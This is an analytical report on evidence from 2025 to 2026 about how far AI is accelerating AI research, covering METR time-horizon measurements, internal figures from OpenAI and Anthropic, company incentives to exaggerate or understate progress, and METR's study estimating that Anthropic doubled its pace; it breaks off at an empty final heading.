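In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model how large an explosion could get once AI can do all AI research. Their model has four inputs: the initial speed-up from automating research, the distance between today's software and its effective limits, how much benefit is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel, and $r$. According to Forethought's newsletter, they conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress from chips and software together, but in the model all the progress comes from software.

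Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in its exact numbers. In November, Lifland's group used a toy model of Davidson's that assumes the software loop will run away, so that model can't help decide whether the loop will.

Other forecasters thought a large acceleration was less likely. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those forecasts are now old, and they cover growth from any source, including faster purchases of chips.

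A runaway loop might also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their condition depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. AI could keep getting better at writing code and optimising algorithms while progressing slowly in other fields, as Tadepalli suggested. Mathematics and parts of chemistry might also advance quickly, since computers can check much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every field. It might not stay uneven, though, because an automated researcher could find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help in medicine and law.

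## Whether test scores predict real work

People who extend METR's trend to forecast the automation of research assume that a model's gains on tests carry over to real work. In November 2026, Naam argued that figures from inside OpenAI and Google contradict this. His comparison implies that leading models, judged by their test scores, should complete tasks of six to nine hours with 80% success. In real work at the two companies, they reached that rate only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes.

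### What the time horizon rests on

METR first fitted its success curves to tasks of very different lengths. Second Thoughts describes 66 single steps from programmers' work, which each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and RE-Bench's machine-learning problems, on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR 2026).

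Most of the values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last two come from METR's May and November updates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
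| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new suite |

The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, the task's weight in locating the curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time but only about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time, so about thirteen of the easy tasks give as much information as one of the hard ones.

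Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit on the model's time horizon. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. When Claude Mythos Preview passed even more of the long tasks, METR warned that the suite could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

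Marcus thought the talk of Mythos "breaking" the graph was misguided, because the model had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% standard and there was plenty of room left at 80%. He is right that METR can measure the 80% horizon for longer, but flawed tasks distort it more than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible as written, a model would have to pass 89% of the others to score 80% overall. On a curve with $\beta = 1$, that alone would halve its measured 80% horizon.

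### From a day's work to a month's

Forecasters often ask when models will complete a month of skilled work, which is about 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8.$$

That takes 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 27 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven. The starting value matters at least as much as the doubling time:

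| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of METR's interval) | 5.1 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours (high end) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

The same trend and model therefore give dates from July 2026 to January 2029, and those dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's. Unlike METR's tasks, most projects that take a person a month involve other people.

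METR listed several ways in which its tasks are easier than ordinary work, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores every task, so the tasks seldom call for judgement about what makes a good answer. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own network. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

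METR has its own evidence that automatic scoring overstates models' abilities. It asked software maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, and they would have rejected about half of it.

### METR's longer and messier tasks

METR answered some of these criticisms on 20 November with a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies them to publicly available models. Some of the new tasks would take a person far longer than anything in the old suite, and others are more open-ended.

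The trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That agrees well with the earlier measurements, since a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every four months, would reach 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. The agreement is encouraging for people who had trusted the trend, though METR changed the tasks in between. The lengths of the longest tasks are also partly estimates, because it is expensive to pay people to work on a test problem for a week.

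Models did much worse where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's new tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

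Designing a useful test is part of an AI researcher's job, so this failure is evidence against the idea that a model with a week-long horizon can do a week of research. But the AI Futures Project had reported in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on preliminary tests of research taste. Performance may depend on whether a model has to choose among ideas or come up with a good one itself.

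### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers thousands of real tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Another AI system reviewed the sessions, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and judging whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, extended the series to October. Agents' success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13% to 35%. Success also varied a great deal with the type of work, which OpenAI calls a "jagged frontier". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*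 (2026) give further rates from the update:

| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Some of the lowest rates are for writing code, the skill in which models have made their best-known gains. This counts against treating a software benchmark as a measure of software work. Task length may explain part of the difference, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than building the code that serves a model to millions of users.

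Naam used OpenAI's success rates to work out a time horizon for real work. He raised OpenAI's figures to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and that chart gave an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

For comparison, he estimated METR-style horizons for the same companies' models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of METR's 80% horizon had corresponded to a gain of about five points. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario had models by now completing software tasks that take a person months, which was more than 100 times too high by the same standard.

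Naam admits that even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings under exponential growth. At four months per doubling, progress would close it in a little over two years. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening.

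### Comparing like with like

METR had not measured the benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison, but they look about right. If GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is for 50% success and $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is about ten hours. Naam's ratio for OpenAI implies nearly nine hours.

The human times are harder to compare. METR's come from people who are skilled but new to the particular problem. Naam notes that someone who works with the same code every day might finish up to ten times sooner, but he answers that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applies, though, it reduces his gaps of 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4. That is close to Redwood Research's earlier estimate that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Whether the factor applies depends on how familiar with the code "a human" was meant to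 be in the time estimates from OpenAI's system, which OpenAI's description doesn't specify.

Errors in those estimates also lower the 80% horizon. If the system estimates that some two-hour tasks take ten minutes, agents will seem to fail at easy work. This makes the measured success curve flatter than the true one, which moves the 80% point to much shorter tasks but may hardly move the 50% point. METR avoids most of this problem on its shorter tasks by timing people directly.

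The choice of 80% turns out to affect the growth rate too. The success curve from METR's method can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = \beta\ln\frac{t}{h},$$

so two success rates at two task lengths are enough to find both the steepness $\beta$ and the 50% horizon $h$. The table applies this to OpenAI's published rates, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and those of four to eight hours as 5.7.

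| OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the horizon on real work doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, but at 80% success it barely grew. The 80% values are rough because they lie far below the task lengths used to calculate them, and they match Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes partly by luck. They still suggest that he found such slow growth because agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at a fair number of short ones.

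Several things could cause that. Researchers may give vague instructions for small jobs, or the agents' tools may break equally often regardless of the model's ability. OpenAI also warned that people change which tasks they delegate as agents improve. If researchers now hand over difficult twenty-minute jobs they used to do themselves, the success rate on jobs of that length could stay flat even though the agents are better.

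Other features of the data make agents look better than they would on METR's tests, where nobody helps them. In its September report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers presumably also avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

A fair comparison would therefore shrink Naam's gap considerably, but probably not eliminate it. At 50% success, a working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, and the difference between newcomers and insiders could account for more than half of that factor on a logarithmic scale. His point about reliability is stronger. If an agent fails one time in five on a twenty-minute job, someone has to check its work, and a company can't dismiss its engineers while it needs them to do that.

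### How the forecasters can answer

Naam's critics reply that forecasts depend more on the trend than on the level. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes the pseudonymous critic Mouthy Infidel, who points out that METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. The first two agree closely. OpenAI's latest models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the index. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's new figure.

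But this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three measures rely heavily on well-defined problems that a computer can mark, and RE-Bench supplied some of METR's own tasks. Even perfect agreement would be little evidence about work that nobody knows how to mark. OpenAI's success rates are better evidence for the forecasters, because they come from real research and have also risen quickly.

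The AI Futures Project can also reply that its forecast already allows for a constant gap between test scores and real work. Naam grants that its forecasters worked in METR's hours all along and said that real tasks might be very different. When Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of a year for the Automated Coder, he meant a year of METR's tasks, and didn't think that replacing a programmer takes year-long projects in real life. The forecast doesn't allow for a widening gap, which would push the date back because each doubling on METR's tasks would bring less than a doubling in useful work.

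### From finished tasks to finished products

Even an agent that completes its tasks may not add much to what an organisation produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If the extra code had gone into improving existing products, downloads would probably have risen more.

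OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between effort and results. By October, its agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian report. Over a slightly longer period, success on tasks of two to four hours only doubled. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company had bought many more chips in the meantime. There were small signs that the agents were saving researchers time, as fewer were asking colleagues for technical help and one team had stopped holding help sessions.

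Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the agents failed at the same kind of work as the models that METR asked to design tests, and experienced researchers judged the work in both cases.

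## What companies report about their own progress, and why it is doubted

OpenAI produced its own success rates on research tasks, deciding what to count and building the AI system that graded the work. Most other evidence about how far AI has taken over AI research also comes from companies that sell AI. Their figures rose quickly during 2026, but they measure different things, and in several cases a company's own model did the rating.

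### What the figures count

In June 2026, Anthropic published its main set of figures in *When AI builds itself*. In September it added an index of research automation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That same month, OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern". Google's best-known figure dates from October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code.

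| Claim | What it counts | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Lines added to production code that company records attribute to Claude | Automatic records |
| Anthropic: a 52-fold speed-up (April 2026) | How much faster Claude made the code that trains one small model | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
| Anthropic: 76% success on open-ended tasks (May 2026) | Coding sessions that clearly succeeded without correction | Claude |
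| Anthropic: fourfold output (March 2026) | What staff think they produce, compared with having no AI | 130 research staff |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research (August 2026) | Work in which AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | Anthropic's own models, using internal records |
| OpenAI: a "research intern" (September 2026) | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days | OpenAI |
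| Google: over a quarter of new code (October 2024) | AI-generated code that engineers reviewed and accepted | Google |

Claude's share of Anthropic's code was in the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But a high share of the code doesn't mean an equally large gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90%, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

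The speed-up figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model. Claude Opus 4 made the training code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The comparison between models is fairly reliable, since the task stayed the same and a computer timed the result. But a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable, so the starting code must have been very inefficient. Anthropic warns against treating the number as a speed-up of real training.

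Anthropic also tested Claude models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had the models suggest a next step. Another Claude, shown how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If those rates hold in general, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of researchers' decisions were poor.

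In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the strong model's lost performance each method recovered. Two people recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring system. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

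The September index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. "Leads" is AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that none of it reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents, which could distort the result if people make important decisions in conversations that leave no written record. The 26% is also easy to misread, because at AL4 a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "drives", a stronger verb than Anthropic's "leads".

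OpenAI set no minimum score for its research intern. In October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about the intern, because the company's definition of one allows for human direction, but that allowance also makes the claim hard to disprove.

In OpenAI's November update, researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on the initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea himself, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

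### Why the figures can't be compared

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by how long a person would take. A person may need only ten minutes to answer an open-ended question. Google's figure for the share of its code generated by AI covers the whole company, where most programmers don't work on AI research.

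Even figures from the same company can be hard to compare. In September OpenAI reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every working day of human labour. Its November figure, according to Infobae, was 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, or about 8 per working day if researchers work five days a week. Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but it gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Those baselines differ because output had already begun to climb in 2025.

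Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that it is risky to have AI rate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ steps, its perplexity is

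$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexities are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, giving it the same probability, but the second divides it into half as many tokens. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is 100.

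Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By this measure, OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly due to how perplexity was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

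### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Companies that need investors benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose products help it build better ones. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public when it published its June figures. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares in November, when METR released its estimate.

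Rules can also help the companies that ask for them, if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. There is more reason to suspect this motive behind some proposals than others. OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. This would add little work for OpenAI, which already does so voluntarily, but OpenAI would also have to keep publishing when the results were embarrassing.

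Companies also have reasons to understate their progress. Crossing a threshold in its safety framework commits a company to stronger safeguards, which may be expensive or delay a release. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is AI doubling the overall pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic judged itself "well short of" this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model. Its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

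Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this calculation and guesses that an uplift of about five would be enough. Kwa (2026) used Greenblatt's rule and got 3.5. To see how much this matters, suppose that overall progress speeds up by $L^a$ when researchers' work speeds up by $L$. If progress doubles at an uplift of $L^*$, then

$$a = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln L^*}.$$

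| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | $a$ | Overall speed-up from a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's rule | About 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.1 |

The same fourfold uplift puts Anthropic well below its threshold on its own assumption and just above it on Greenblatt's. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, so the last two estimates aren't independent. The table shows that a company can avoid a duty, perhaps without meaning to, through its choice of one uncertain number. It doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, since the true uplift was probably below four. Anthropic also said that human research, not AI, had produced Mythos Preview's unusually large gains, but that it couldn't publish the supporting details.

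Two months later, in a June article, Anthropic called the fourfold estimate plausible and used it as evidence that AI was speeding up its work. The article doesn't contradict the system card, because uplift and acceleration are different things. But Anthropic had to show in the system card that a threshold was still distant, and it wrote the article to persuade the public that something important was happening.

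Outsiders have trouble checking claims of either kind, because the companies may not have released their strongest models. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's system cards put its pace of progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Companies may have good commercial reasons for keeping such details secret, but Naam points out that OpenAI now publishes much that Anthropic withholds. He calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

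### How well people judge their own speed

Even staff who want to answer honestly may be wrong about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did real tasks from their projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had been about 20% slower with it, as Kwa recounts.

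Someone who thinks a job took eight hours when it took twelve has overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold uplift would be about 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from code output. But there is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error. The trial was small, it used tools from early 2025, and part of the error came from inexperience with AI, which is less of a problem at Anthropic. The trial is much better evidence that people misjudge their speed than that AI slows programmers down today.

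According to Kwa, developers were so keen to use AI by the time of METR's 2026 follow-up that METR could no longer run a proper randomised trial. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, the trial will understate how useful it is. Their refusals suggest that they find the tools valuable, but the developers in the 2025 trial also believed that they were benefiting.

Anthropic cites this problem in its June article and expects the true uplift was somewhat below four. Its figures for code output avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's impression, but they also count wordy and barely useful code. The average per person can also be misleading because Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, so salespeople would lower the average if they started writing a little code.

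Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times the next quarter, though in his experience the newer models weren't much wordier.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, rather than how much faster they felt. The median answer was up to 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with the agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical and people who lost the best agents might still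 have had weaker ones, but it is much lower than the fourfold estimate at Anthropic.

### METR's review of a risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR published a review of this part of the report in May, and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

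METR thought the survey had too few respondents, offered too narrow a choice of answers and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which in such a small survey could make staff look more united than they were. METR recommended surveying more people and reporting other evidence that might reveal a change earlier.

It also found that Anthropic had reasoned mainly about whether AI could automate research completely and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal before then. METR's own November estimate suggests that such a speedup later happened at Anthropic.

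METR would probably have rejected the original report's conclusion based only on the evidence in that report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This kind of reassurance is available only for released models, because the public has little chance to notice what a model can do if a company uses it only internally.

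Anthropic had given METR unpublished material for the review, and METR expected the company to correct the public version. The company was therefore willing to let outsiders find its mistakes. But the evidence it had published for its conclusion was poor, even though the conclusion was sound, and readers without METR's access would have struggled to spot the miscounted answer.

### Why the reports still deserve some trust

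Companies sometimes publish information that hurts them commercially. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI also revealed how little one of its safety restrictions had reduced training overall, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to look cautious. In the week after it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed.

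Warnings are weaker evidence, because a company that calls its technology dangerous is also calling it powerful. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI claimed to have its AI research intern. Such rules could limit OpenAI's own work, so the appeal wasn't just advertising. Anthropic was more guarded in its June article, where it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That doesn't commit it to anything until they do.

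Rival companies agree that AI is speeding up their research, but they share many of the same incentives, so their agreement alone proves little. Their disagreement about the size of the effect is more informative. OpenAI reported a gain of 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 17% above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds across leading models since late 2024, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. OpenAI's report is more believable because the company published a modest number when it could have tried to match its rival with a more dramatic one.

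Some claims have held up when outsiders examined them. In September, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9, though its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz saw the result as consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. But METR depended on Anthropic for access to the evidence, and other researchers can't repeat the check without similar access.

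## The outside assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace came from an eleven-week study inside the company, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had begun arranging the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything would soon prevent a further speedup. It feared that if AI greatly sped up AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly.

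### What METR could examine

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's list of the data it received, which Mowshowitz reproduces, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, surveys, records of code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also supplied data on gains in the efficiency of its algorithms and on which employees had contributed to which advances. METR believed that the two employees who helped it most knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up.

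The interviews, however, left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR never tried the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to. METR could look at sample tasks and graded answers to see how Anthropic had tested the models, but it couldn't repeat the tests.

Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the study does not establish how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety.

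The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models recently: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These are code names that Anthropic used with METR. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR recorded when each became available to most Anthropic employees. This date also matters because a model can start helping with research well before the public hears of it.

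### What METR concluded

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR also drew on other evidence for its overall conclusion. Most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was less sure about vaguer work, and some team members disagreed with the overall judgement.

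METR had not expected such a large change, for reasons given in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. Easy discoveries run out, and past progress depended heavily on buying more computing power, so a company would probably need a large increase in some other input to double its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The remaining possible explanations were more staff, better use of existing resources and help from AI.

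Anthropic's employees disagreed about which of these causes mattered most. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Its guess that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up applies only to October 2026, and Anthropic's researchers had no agreed figure to compare it with.

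AI contributed mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

METR was also unsure of its finding that there would be no major bottleneck over the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so further evidence might have changed it again.

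### How the estimate moves with the analysis

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how the tests vary in difficulty, which can stretch or compress parts of the scale. If an assumption stretches the top of the scale, where the newest models are, recent progress looks faster. METR tried other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

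The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. If this accounted for the whole difference, the company's true earlier pace would have been about 36% higher than its own index showed, since $1.9/1.4 \approx 1.36$. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is presumably the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

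The table converts each estimate into months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Earlier progress that fits into 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 13 months |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 months |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 35 months |

The first row would mean hardly any acceleration, and the last would mean nearly three years of progress in one.

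METR also had to decide whether Anthropic had made a single jump or moved to a lasting faster pace. After a single jump, scores would be higher but would then rise as slowly as before. The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4, which came after the apparent jump, made a lasting change look more likely. However, Anthropic's progress had been fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison.

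METR lists other reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real use. It could be too high because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check. More and more of the tests are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's best models.

The public index scores alone are therefore good evidence of some acceleration but much weaker evidence of a doubling. METR's confidence in the doubling depended heavily on evidence that readers can't see.

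### Whether a twelvefold uplift fits a doubled pace

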